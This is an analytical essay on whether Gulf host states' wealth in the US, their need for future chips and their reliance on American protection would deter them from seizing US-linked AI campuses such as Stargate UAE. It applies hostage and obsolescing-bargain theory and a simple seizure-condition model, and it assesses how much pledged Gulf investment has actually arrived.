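# Mutual economic hostages as a deterrent to the seizure of AI campuses in partner states

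## What is at stake in a Gulf AI campus, and why might a host seize it?

An AI campus is a site, or a linked group of sites, with its own power supply and data centers built to train or run artificial intelligence models. Since 2025, American companies have been helping state-backed firms in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia build very large ones. American firms design the chips, and the US government decides which ones may be exported, but the campuses are in another country, the host state. The host government could in principle take control of a campus, or of the chips inside it, against the will of the foreign company that owns or operates them. It could do so without taking legal title, by sending in soldiers and replacing the people who administer the computers.

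A Gulf government would arguably be foolish to seize an AI campus. It keeps much of its wealth in the United States, expects future chips from American companies and relies on American forces for protection, and it would be risking all of that for some buildings full of hardware. The Americans, meanwhile, have put expensive machines within the host's reach. Each side therefore holds something the other would hate to lose, an arrangement known as mutual hostages. Whether these hostages are enough to prevent a seizure depends first on what the parties are building, who owns it and what a host would get by taking it.

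### The UAE-US AI Campus

Donald Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president, unveiled the largest of these projects in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would have 5 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity on 10 square miles of land, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the campus at full capacity could use as much as a quarter of the electricity the whole UAE uses now.

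G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). So a decision by G42 is close to being a decision by the state.

The Americans wanted electricity and capital, and the UAE wanted chips. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) reports that American power grids were reaching their limits just as the Gulf offered cheap energy and a very large pool of money. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed, in return for the chips, to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

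The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that Reuters prices at $30 billion. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners, with the first 200 megawatts (MW) planned for 2026. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) projected about 100,000 Nvidia chips for that phase. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, puts the 200 MW at 253,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an older Nvidia chip used as a yardstick) and $7.6 billion of capital in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. It puts the full gigawatt at about 2 million H100-equivalents and $37.9 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, the full 5 GW campus would cost roughly $190 billion.

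Probably none of the campus is running yet. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), promised the 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026 the target was the end of the year, as TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* shows that in late October G42 still gave only the year. On 23 November Epoch AI listed the site as under construction with no working capacity, and projected the 200 MW for December. That projection is somewhat uncertain because the newest high-resolution image behind it dates from November 2025.

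For now, the argument over seizure mostly concerns machines that are not yet running, though the UAE does have AI chips elsewhere. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot in which Abu Dhabi officials check food-import applications with OpenAI's models, which run on chips in Emirati data centers.

In September 2026 six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus after Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers, and four of them said that the single site would probably become a network spread across the country. The first phase would still go ahead near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, with some added protection against air attack. Officials were also considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including the military's. G42 said that work was progressing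 as planned. If the sources are right, the change matters for seizure as well as for missile defense, because taking or retaking several hardened sites behind Emirati air defenses would be different from taking or retaking one campus beside an American garrison.

### Landlord, owner and tenant

The host's side already owns much of the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, so a seizure there would look little like a government marching into an American data center.

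The buildings' developer is Khazna Data Centers, whose majority shareholder is G42 (Khazna Data Centers, *Khazna welcomes MGX and Silver Lake as strategic minority investors*, 2025). One of Khazna's two minority investors, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, has the same chairman as G42, Sheikh Tahnoun (Middle East AI News, *Khazna welcomes MGX & Silverlake as e& makes $2.2 billion exit*). The other, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, also has a minority stake in G42 (MEED, *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*). So does Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion and took a board seat (Arab News, *Oil to algorithms*, 2025). Some Americans would therefore own part of the company that carried out the seizure.

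Ownership of the land and the power plants is less clear. Mubadala owned the land under Khazna's earlier sites, according to S&P Global (2025), and state-controlled companies dominate Abu Dhabi's electricity supply, so state entities most likely own both here too.

Epoch AI judges that G42 probably owns the chips in Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. G42 says it is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. A lease would fit OpenAI's current preference for renting computing power over owning data centers, which Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*.

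Later parts of the campus may differ. Patel and colleagues describe an import quota of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, of which G42 would keep a fifth and American companies would take the rest. The two governments have reserved the computing for American hyperscalers (the operators of the largest clouds) and approved cloud providers. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that by October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining.

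Suppose that G42 owns the first 200 MW, chips included, and rents it to OpenAI. A company under the host's control would then already own the $7.6 billion of equipment, so a seizure would give the host only the use of the machines and control over which programs run on them and for whom. The host would also lose the rent. If the computing is worth V a year to the host and the tenant pays R a year, the yearly gain is V − R, before counting any punishment. In ordinary times that is likely to be small or negative, since OpenAI has the models and customers that make the chips profitable. The gain becomes large when the host wants computing that it cannot simply buy, either because its tenants or Washington would forbid the work or because computing is scarce everywhere.

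Where an American company owns the chips outright, a host that seized the campus would also gain the hardware, and would forgo only the rent on land, buildings and power. That case exactly fits the definition of expropriation, a government's taking of foreign-owned property, and under the reported quota it would cover most of the chips. A seizure might also capture a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Patel and colleagues point out that weights can cost billions of dollars to produce yet fit into a few terabytes. But a host that wanted the weights would do better to copy them quietly than to seize the campus.

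Patel and colleagues found Saudi Arabia's AI capacity more scattered than the UAE's. Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, announced plans in May 2025 for up to 500 MW of AMD systems and another 500 MW of Nvidia's over five years. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, reports that in November 2025 Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data center with Humain for his AI company, xAI. The same day, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 to both Humain and G42. The next definite step is smaller, at around 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, in phases from the last quarter of 2026. For now, there is less to seize in Saudi Arabia, and much of what has been announced has yet to be delivered.

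### Where the worry comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned against building AI computing clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships in June 2024, almost a year before the campus was planned. The essay series *Situational Awareness* argued that the clusters then being planned might train and run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Building them in these countries would expose the model weights to theft, and would let the rulers physically seize the data centers once the race to AGI intensified, then build and run AGI themselves. Aschenbrenner added that the rulers might never need to act, since an unspoken threat would already put the technology at their mercy, and compared the danger with America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s.

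Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Arab News in September 2025 that the United States could retract or limit chip licenses. Winter-Levy said the Gulf states had leverage too, since they could stop paying, go back to buying from China, or "even try to seize control of the chips". The word "even" suggests that seizure would be a last resort. On this account, a host would seize the chips as part of a dispute with the United States, which Washington may have started.

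A host's motive affects how easily it can be deterred. A ruler who believes that AGI is months away may care little about penalties that take years to do damage. A host that has already lost its chip licenses has less to fear from that penalty. An argument that seizure would be irrational has to hold in these cases as well as when relations are good.

### The case that seizure would defeat itself

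The opposing argument rests on wealth, chips and protection. The version given here combines points from different writers, who mostly make them while discussing something else. None of those writers joins all three into a single case against seizure.

Patel and colleagues describe Gulf capital as moving in both directions. G42 has a 10 MW data center in Fort Worth, Texas, and a 70 MW campus in upstate New York. Mubadala, in their 2025 account, owns 82 percent of GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that supplies the Pentagon. They think total commitments could approach a trillion dollars with the sovereign wealth funds joining in. OpenAI cites an Emirati commitment of $1.4 trillion to the United States. Such commitments are pledges, and Washington cannot freeze money that has not arrived. It could, however, block the owners of the data centers and shares from using them while leaving ownership unchanged.

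Winter-Levy argues that Gulf states may build AI of their own but will still depend on advanced chips that, for now, only the United States can produce at scale. Patel and colleagues likewise expect the deals to deepen the region's reliance on American hardware and software, and in May 2025 they judged that the Chinese company Huawei lacked the capacity to sell its AI chips abroad. Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin are less sure that the Gulf has no other supplier. Their essay *If Compute is the New Oil*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats China as a viable alternative with less advanced technology but looser controls.

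Patel and colleagues mention protection only in passing. They note that the UAE is already part of the American security fabric and that American forces operate bases there, but they do not say that a seizure would put the presence of those forces in doubt. That is an obvious inference, though, and protection may be the largest stake, because a rich state can manage with slower chips and a smaller fortune more easily than without a defender.

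Set out in steps, the joined argument is this:

1. A seizure would give the host control and use of the chips on its soil, and in many cases little that it does not already own.
2. Washington can freeze a large part of the host's wealth.
3. Chips age, and only American companies can supply good replacements in quantity.
4. The host relies on American forces for its defense.
5. Washington would respond to a seizure by using all of this leverage, and the host expects that it would.
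6. The host values what it would then lose above what it would gain.
7. Therefore the host will not seize the campus.

The argument is strong mainly because the host would suffer several different kinds of loss at once. A government that had moved its money out of dollars to prepare for a freeze would still need chips, and one that had stockpiled spare parts would still need air defense.

But Washington may hesitate to use its leverage, however large, because doing so would also hurt the United States. CSIS calls the relationship one of "asymmetric interdependence", in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI capacity quickly, and concludes that computing will tie the United States to the region more tightly than official doctrine allows. The host also chooses when to compare the losses and gains from a seizure, and may weigh them differently than an outsider would.

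The stakes on each side are as follows.

| | Held by the United States and its companies | Held by the host |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Gulf assets under American jurisdiction, such as G42's data centers and Mubadala's GlobalFoundries shares | Payments under existing contracts, and investment pledged to American AI sites |
| Computing | Licenses for later chips, with spares and software | Chips already installed, and the land, buildings and power that they need |
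| Security | Military protection | Bases for American forces, such as Al Dhafra |
| Other partners | The choice of where to build next | A return to Chinese suppliers |

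## How can a hostage make seizure a bad bargain?

No court can force a host government to keep a promise not to seize a campus. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes can issue legally binding judgments against governments, but it cannot extract more compensation than the host is willing to pay, as Thomas and Worrall (1990) note in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*. The host will therefore keep its promise only while that serves it better than seizing the campus, and a hostage can make seizure the worse choice.

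### Hostages in place of trust

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) suggested learning from gangsters and ancient despots how to make agreements work between parties who don't trust each other and have no law to appeal to. The ancients exchanged hostages, and drank wine from the same glass to show that it wasn't poisoned. Schelling thought the nuclear balance of terror was a huge modern version of the hostage exchange. Each superpower left its people undefended against the other's missiles, which in effect made them hostages without sending them abroad.

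So a hostage can stay at home if the other side can reach it. Money in a New York account and a chip order that Washington can cancel both qualify. But the holder also has to know how much the hostage is worth to the giver, and Schelling saw no easy way to find out. For example, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't dislike her.

Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* recounts a failed use of a hostage in twelfth-century England. King Stephen was attacking Newbury Castle, which John Marshal held for Stephen's rival, Matilda. John offered to surrender if no relief came within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. He then used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen let William live. He had overestimated William's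 value to John, and John had less to fear because Stephen was not the sort of man to carry out the threat.

Stephen's difficulty is general. Schelling points out that a threat is meant to prevent an act, so once the act has happened, carrying out the threat no longer serves that purpose but still harms whoever made it. A host might expect Washington to reason, after a seizure, that the chips are lost and a freeze would only add to the damage.

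Schelling's remedy is for the threatening side to give up its freedom to back down. A buyer willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house can get it for $16,000 by making a binding bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the buyer pays more. The seller can see that the buyer now has no reason to raise the offer. A law requiring a freeze after any seizure would work similarly, though less well if the president could waive it.

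Such a law would have to define seizure precisely. Schelling warns that a threat with vague limits is easy to escape, because when it is tested both sides will want to find that nobody has crossed the line. Seizure is hard to define for a campus like Stargate UAE. If G42 already owns the chips and replaces the people who run them, its lawyers could call that a dispute with a tenant.

### What makes a good hostage

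Friedman uses a sale of rice to show why a hostage can work better than a deposit. A seller who fears that the buyer will refuse delivery can ask for part of the price in advance, but then the seller has a reason to keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer leaves his eldest son with the seller instead, the buyer still has a strong reason to accept delivery, but the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy.

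The economist Oliver Williamson brought the idea into the study of business contracts. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguishes threats, which one party makes to gain an advantage over a rival, from commitments, which parties make to support an exchange, and argues that economists had neglected commitments. Williamson (1985) develops the argument more fully in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, with a model that a few round numbers can illustrate.

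Suppose a supplier spends $20 on equipment that is useless for any other customer, and will spend another $50 to make the goods. The price is $70. If the market then falls and the buyer can resell the goods for only $60, the buyer will cancel to avoid losing $10. Canceling is wasteful because the supplier has already bought the equipment, and goods worth $60 would cost only $50 more to make. If the buyer has posted a hostage worth $20, canceling would lose the buyer $20 and taking delivery only $10, so the sale goes ahead.

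In this simple model the best hostage is money, because the forfeited $20 exactly covers the supplier's loss. Williamson explains that money can be a bad choice in practice, because a supplier who stands to collect the bond may keep to the letter of the contract while provoking the buyer into canceling, or may claim to have bought equipment that it never bought. For the same reason, he advises a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage to send the ugly one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her.

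A hostage that is useless to its holder removes the holder's temptation to cheat, but it also leaves the holder with nothing of value if the giver cheats. Williamson recommends this kind of hostage for sorting reliable partners from unreliable ones, and a hostage that both sides value when the holder needs compensation.

By this test, Gulf assets in the United States make a fairly good hostage as long as Washington would only freeze them, because a freeze hurts the owner and brings the US Treasury little. Confiscation would bring the Treasury a great deal, and a host that suspected Washington of wanting the money would have reason to move it elsewhere in advance.

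The chips in the Gulf are a much worse hostage, because they are valuable to the side that holds them. Williamson assumes that a hostage is never worth more to the holder than to the giver, because otherwise the two could agree on a sale. Export controls can prevent that sale. A host that wants computing power for work Washington forbids might value the chips above their market price but have no lawful way to buy them.

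Chips that have not yet left the United States avoid this problem because the host cannot seize them. Williamson describes a similar arrangement, in which pairs of firms each build a plant to supply the other. If the trade breaks down, each is left with a plant it cannot fully use, so both have reason to continue, even though neither ever holds the other's property. The arrangement with chips is less even, because a chipmaker with other customers waiting could sell the undelivered chips elsewhere. The American side therefore loses less by stopping deliveries, which makes its threat to do so easier to believe.

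### Sunk investment and the promise of more

The bargain also changes over time. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company builds a mine abroad, it can insist on good terms because the host needs its money and skill. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, and the host can demand more.

Vernon's idea first applied to natural resources, and scholars have disputed whether it holds for manufacturing. Thomas and Worrall cite a study of Mexico's car industry in which local businesses came to depend on the foreign companies and lobbied for them, so power may have shifted toward the companies. Thomas and Worrall still think the host's position generally improves in manufacturing too. An AI campus resembles both kinds of investment, because the buildings and chips are stuck in the host country but the host will want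 newer chips every few years.

Thomas and Worrall model the problem as a game that an investor and a host government repeat every year. The investor decides how much to put in. Chance then affects how much the project produces, and the host either accepts its agreed payment or takes the whole output. If the game lasted a single year, the host would take everything, and an investor who foresaw this would invest nothing. When the game has no final year, a host that takes everything loses all later investment, because the investor never invests again.

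For a host that is indifferent to risk, the agreement survives as long as

t + δW ≥ r

Here t is the host's agreed payment this year, r is this year's total output, and W is the value, as of next year, of everything the host will receive from then on if it keeps the agreement. The discount factor δ is how much the host values a dollar next year relative to a dollar today.

A bigger investment raises r, which makes seizure more tempting. The investor therefore starts with less than the amount that would maximize total profit, and promises to pay the host later instead of now. As those payments come closer, W grows and the investor can safely put in more.

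In one of their examples, good and bad years are equally likely and a bad year produces nothing. If the host values next year's dollar at 80 cents and the investor sets the terms, investment starts at about 18 percent of the efficient amount and rises to 40 percent after one good year, 90 percent after two and the full amount after three. If the host values next year's dollar at less than about 67 cents, investment never reaches the efficient amount.

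The abstract of the version published in 1994 presents the result as an extension of Vernon's. The investor's expected future returns decline over time, and the host's rise. In this model the host's growing share keeps it from seizing the investment, so the investor pays for security by giving up part of the returns.

Stargate UAE's planned phases look a little like this pattern. They are weak evidence that anyone chose phases for that reason, because builders also phase large projects when they lack power, chips or money.

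The basic model assumes that the equipment wears out within a year and that the host cannot run the project alone. AI chips last longer, and a host with good engineers might keep them working. Thomas and Worrall say that allowing the host a less efficient technology of its own would not change the nature of their results, but it would give the host more to gain by breaking the agreement.

The boycott might also not be permanent. After a seizure, the investor and the host could both profit by doing business again, and a host that expects this has less to fear. Thomas and Worrall recognize this problem and devote a section of their paper to agreements that would survive renegotiation.

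The temptation also varies over time. In the model, it is strongest when output is high, because output is what the host would take. Tomz and Wright (2008) likewise expect opportunistic governments to be most tempted in booms, when payments to investors are largest, though they add that leaders may also expropriate out of desperation. For a campus, the equivalent of a boom would be a worldwide shortage of computing power.

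### Expecting the gains to continue

Future gains restrain a host only if it expects to receive them. The political scientist Dale Copeland made a similar point about war. Liberals had argued that trade makes states peaceful because they do not want to lose it, and realists had argued that dependence makes states insecure and so more likely to fight. Copeland thought each side was right under different conditions, depending on "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment", as quoted in a roundtable at H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians.

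On this view, a state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace. But if a state that depends on trade comes to expect a cutoff, its leaders fear losing raw materials and markets and have more incentive to start crises to protect their commercial interests, according to the publisher's description of Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War*.

A gap in the theory limits its use for prediction. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that work of this kind does not trace expectations about trade to objective features of the international system. Analysts may then infer a state's expectations from what it later did, which makes the theory almost impossible to disprove. Gartzke credits Copeland with an impressive wealth of evidence but finds that ambiguities in the theory and method make it harder to tell what that evidence shows.

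Copeland's reasoning about wars also applies to seizing a data center, though few people think that would be a war. A Gulf government that expects American chips every year has a reason to leave the campus alone. If it becomes convinced that Washington is about to stop the supply, it loses that reason, and the chips already in the country become more valuable to seize because they are harder to replace.

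### The seizure condition

These ideas fit into one comparison. The host seizes when

G > C + q × (H + F)

- G is the gain from controlling the seized hardware.
- C is the loss that is certain to follow, whatever Washington does, such as the tenant's rent.
- q is the chance that Washington punishes the seizure.
- H is the value of the assets abroad that the host would then lose.
- F is the present value of the future chips, investment and protection that it would also lose.

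Present value is what a stream of future benefits is worth to the host today. Where G42 owns the machines and OpenAI rents them, G is the present value of the computing and C includes the present value of the rent. If American companies would stop deliveries even without an order from Washington, the lost chips count toward C, not F.

Using a single q for every penalty is a simplification, since Washington might cut off chips and leave the money alone. A more exact version would give each penalty its own probability. The condition also assumes the host is risk-neutral, but a cautious government would give extra weight to the chance of a very large loss.

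Rearranging shows how believable the threat has to be. Seizure pays only if q is below

(G − C) / (H + F)

In an invented example, the hardware is worth $30 billion to the host, and seizing it would lose the host $5 billion in rent. The host has $60 billion in assets within Washington's reach and values its future chips, investment and protection at $40 billion. The threshold is then (30 − 5)/(60 + 40), or 25 percent, and any higher chance of punishment is enough to deter. If the host puts the chance at 50 percent, it expects to lose $55 billion (the rent plus half of the $100 billion at risk) in order to gain $30 billion, so it leaves the campus alone.

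The deterrent is strong in this example because the stakes abroad are four times the net prize. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Change from the starting case | New figures | Expected loss, against a gain of 30 | Does the host seize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | q = 50%, H = 60, F = 40 | 55 | No |
| Washington is unlikely to punish | q = 20% | 25 | Yes |
| The host has already lost its assets abroad | H = 0 | 25 | Yes |
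| The ruler feels only two-fifths of the punishment | H = 24, F = 16 | 25 | Yes |
| The ruler heavily discounts the future | F = 10 | 40 | No |
| The host misjudges the response | q = 50%, but the host believes 20% | 55, but the host believes 25 | Yes, by mistake |

### How deterrence fails

**The threat is not believable.** Washington may have good reasons not to punish, and the host can work them out. Raising H could even lower q, because freezing a vast sum might frighten other foreign investors in the United States. The host can also act before Washington makes the threat, which Schelling observes is the best defense against one. If Washington waits for a crisis before saying what it would do, the host may already have seized the campus.

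A hostage that is already lost does not deter seizure, because punishment deters only if good behavior avoids it. Schelling noted that a threat of massive destruction needs an implicit promise of restraint if the enemy complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, complain that most international relations scholars have focused on the threat and neglected the promise. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, argues that making a threat more severe and believable can also undermine the assurance that the target will escape harm by complying.

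Let p be the chance that the host loses H and F even if it does not seize. The condition then uses q − p in place of q. In the example, if the host expects a 50 percent chance of punishment after a seizure but a 30 percent chance of losing both anyway, the effective q is only 20 percent and the host seizes. If Washington has already frozen the money and stopped the chips, the difference is close to zero. Thomas and Worrall give a real case in a footnote. After the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka in 1963 over a takeover of oil companies' property, the Sri Lankan government took nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing businesses, having "nothing further to lose".

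The United States therefore weakens its deterrent whenever it uses the hostage for some other purpose. If it threatens to withhold chips over the host's ties to China, for example, it may get its way on those ties but leave the host less sure of being rewarded for not seizing the campus.

**A ruler may not bear the full loss.** H and F are losses to a country, but its ruler decides whether to seize the campus. A ruler who could stay in power and keep a private fortune while the country became poorer would count only part of those losses. In *Punishing the Prince*, McGillivray and Smith argue for punishing individual leaders instead of the nations they represent, partly because relations can then recover under a new leader.

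This failure seems less likely in Abu Dhabi than in many countries, because the ruling family would feel losses at G42 and MGX directly through Sheikh Tahnoun. But if the family feared losing power, it might still accept those losses.

**The ruler heavily discounts the future.** The two kinds of hostage differ most in this case. If the future benefits are worth 4 a year indefinitely and the ruler discounts them at 10 percent a year, F is 4/0.10 = 40. At a discount rate of 40 percent, F is 10. Heavy discounting does not shrink the assets abroad in the same way, because a freeze would take effect at once.

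That is why impatience alone does not cause a seizure in the table. It does mean the threat must be more credible, since the chance of punishment needed to deter a seizure rises from 25 percent to 25/70, or about 36 percent. At 30 percent, a patient ruler would hold back but an impatient one would seize. A ruler who expected to be overthrown soon, or who thought AGI was months away, would be impatient in this sense.

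**The host misjudges the response.** In the last row of the table, the punishment is likely and severe, but the host underestimates it. The host expects a net gain of 5, when the correct estimate is a net loss of 25. Both countries end up worse off than if they had understood each other.

Adding to the hostage is an expensive way to fix this. A host that believes q is 20 percent would need more than 125 at stake before it held back, but with 100 at stake it would only need to be persuaded that q is above 25 percent. A clear private warning might do that at no expense, if the host believed it. Schelling adds that some parties do better by being hard to reach, since a threat cannot deter someone who never receives it. A host bent on seizure would therefore have a reason to avoid asking what Washington would do.

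### Pressure short of seizure

A host that would lose by seizing the campus can still profit from its ability to seize it. Schelling estimated that an ordinary high-school graduate in the 1950s could earn $3,000 or $4,000 a year but could destroy a hundred times that much. The graduate would do well as an extortionist if there were a safe way to collect a fraction of the damage in return for not causing it. A government with foreign property on its soil can collect much more safely because it can present the payment as a new contract.

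Suppose, in the earlier example, that a seizure would cost the American owners and tenants 40. The host starts a dispute that has a 10 percent chance of escalating into a seizure that neither side wants. The Americans should be willing to pay up to 4, their expected loss, to settle it. The host's own expected loss limits how hard it will push but does not remove this leverage.

The host can also proceed in small steps. Schelling notes that if retaliation comes only in the "large economy size", the other side can do the forbidden thing a little at a time and never commit the dramatic act that would trigger it. A host might ask for more rent, then for a larger share of the chips than the fifth reported for G42, then for its own staff in the control room and priority for its own work. If the host has 100 at stake abroad, a step that gains it 2 is worth taking as long as it raises the chance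 of full punishment by less than two percentage points. Freezing a sovereign fund over a rent increase would look absurd, so the early steps probably add almost nothing to that chance. Together, the steps might give the host much of what it would have gained by sending in soldiers.

Schelling's answer is to divide the punishment too. A donor that threatens to end all foreign aid over one misuse of funds will seem to be bluffing, but a threat to cut the aid a little for each misuse is believable. Washington could likewise delay a shipment of chips each time the host breaks a term. This works better with future supply than with frozen assets, because officials can slow deliveries gradually and speed them up again when the host complies.

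Washington can use its own hostages in the same way, by asking for new concessions before it approves the next chips. Some renegotiation is therefore likely even if mutual hostages prevent every seizure. The investor in Thomas and Worrall's model expects the host's share to grow and takes its profit early. An American company that counted on the hostages to preserve its original terms for the life of the campus would probably pay too much to build there.

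## How much Gulf wealth could the United States actually withhold?

Emirati officials put the UAE's financial commitment to the United States at either $1.4 trillion or $1 trillion. Neither figure is a good estimate of H, the assets abroad that a host would lose if Washington punished a seizure. The $1.4 trillion is a pledge, most of it still unspent. The $1 trillion is supposed to be direct investment the UAE has already made, but an official American count of Emirati direct investment came to only $38 billion.

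A better estimate includes only the assets that Gulf governments already own in the United States and that a president could lawfully stop them from using.

### Promises and deliveries

The White House announced the UAE's $1.4 trillion commitment on 21 March 2025, three days after Sheikh Tahnoun dined with Trump in Washington. Adamson (2025) notes in *The UAE’s Trump-Era AI Strategy* that getting more AI chips was a top priority of the sheikh's trip. The commitment runs for ten years, so it averages $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual output.

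It was never clear how the UAE would reach the $1.4 trillion total. Reuters reported in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* that the White House did not explain it. Some of the deals were old, and Gulf Daily News reported that only an aluminum smelter appeared to be fully new. The framework covers procurement as well as investment, according to Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge*, so an Emirati airline's purchases of American planes count toward the total.

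Saudi Arabia and Qatar have made promises on the same scale. In November 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the Saudi pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The White House valued its May 2025 agreement with Qatar at $1.2 trillion of "economic exchange", a term broad enough to include ordinary trade. The three headline figures total about $3.6 trillion.

Deliveries are much smaller. *Delivering on Promises*, by the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, a business group that promotes the relationship, counts more than $100 billion of investments, purchases and other deals in the year after Trump's May 2025 visit to Abu Dhabi. Its list includes Boeing orders of $38 billion from Emirates, $14.5 billion from Etihad and $13 billion from Flydubai, which make up $65.5 billion of the total if the council counted all three. The list also includes a $60 billion plan for American companies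 to expand oil and gas production in the UAE, which is investment in the opposite direction.

Official lists of this kind often mix money going in both directions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) includes a cloud computing project that is supposed to add $181 billion to the UAE's digital economy, a sum that no American order could freeze.

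Emirati officials say their $1.4 trillion US investment plan is ahead of its first-year targets. In June 2026, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and the US commerce secretary reviewed a progress report that put the UAE significantly ahead, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, made the same claim in October but disclosed neither the targets nor an itemized total, as EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026) reported. The claim may well be true, but if the first-year targets are low, investment could still be far behind an even pace of $140 billion a year.

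Some of the money has arrived. XRG, the international arm of Abu Dhabi's national oil company, has bought 11.7 percent of the first phase of a gas export plant in Texas, and MGX owns 15 percent of TikTok's new American company. For Qatar, official figures show almost no new direct investment. SelectUSA (2026), a Commerce Department program that promotes investment, lists an inflow of $13 million in 2025 and a total position of $4 billion, slightly less than the year before.

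Sovereign funds in the region invested a record $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly half of it in the United States, according to Belbagi (2026), in *Where will Gulf sovereign wealth funds focus their security investments?*. At that pace, about $26 billion every six months, the funds would need almost 70 years to invest the $3.6 trillion pledged. The comparison is a little unfair to the Gulf states, since purchases and spending by private companies also count toward the pledges, but it gives a rough idea of how much remains to be fulfilled.

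### Why a pledge is a weak hostage

If Washington turned away a Gulf fund's promised investment, the fund would keep the money and lose only the difference between what it expected to earn in the United States and what it could earn elsewhere.

Suppose a fund has $100 billion left to invest, and American projects would earn it one percentage point a year more than the best alternative for ten years. Being shut out of the United States would cost the fund $1 billion a year, a loss worth about $6 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent. If the fund had already invested the $100 billion in American assets, a freeze would block its access to all of it.

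An unspent pledge therefore adds nothing to H in the seizure condition, and only a little to F, the value of future dealings. It is instead a hostage held by the host, which can withhold the money from a president who has boasted about it. Adamson expected the UAE to use its pledge this way in 2025, as leverage to loosen American limits on chip exports.

### The trillion-dollar claim

When the Commerce Department eased chip exports to the UAE in July 2026, it justified the change partly by describing the country as a major source of foreign direct investment, "valued at over $1 trillion" (background to the rule, Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*). The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Economic Cooperation* makes the same claim. Editorji's *UAE strengthens US tech ties, exits OPEC* reports that Al Otaiba treats the sum as separate from the pledge,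 with $1 trillion already invested and another $1.4 trillion to come. Emirati officials were still using the figure at a New York investment forum in November, according to Fitzgerald (2026), *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum*.

The Commerce Department's own statistics show far less than $1 trillion. SelectUSA (2024) put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $38.1 billion at the end of 2022, which is probably where commentators in 2025 got their figure of $38 billion. Growth since then cannot explain a gap that large. Direct investment from all countries came to $5.86 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026). Japan had the most, at $827 billion. If the UAE had more than $1 trillion, it would be the largest direct investor, with over a sixth of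 the total.

Most of the gap probably comes from the definition of direct investment. An investment is "direct" only if the investor, alone or with affiliates, controls at least 10 percent of a company's voting stock. Sovereign funds mostly buy smaller stakes, bonds, and shares in private funds. A billion dollars of Apple stock, for example, would not appear in the direct-investment figures. The Bureau also values holdings at historical cost, which leaves out much of the gain on anything the UAE bought long ago.

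The official figure may be too low even for the investments it is meant to measure. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council puts the UAE's current investments in American energy at $85 billion, more than twice the official 2022 total for all industries combined.

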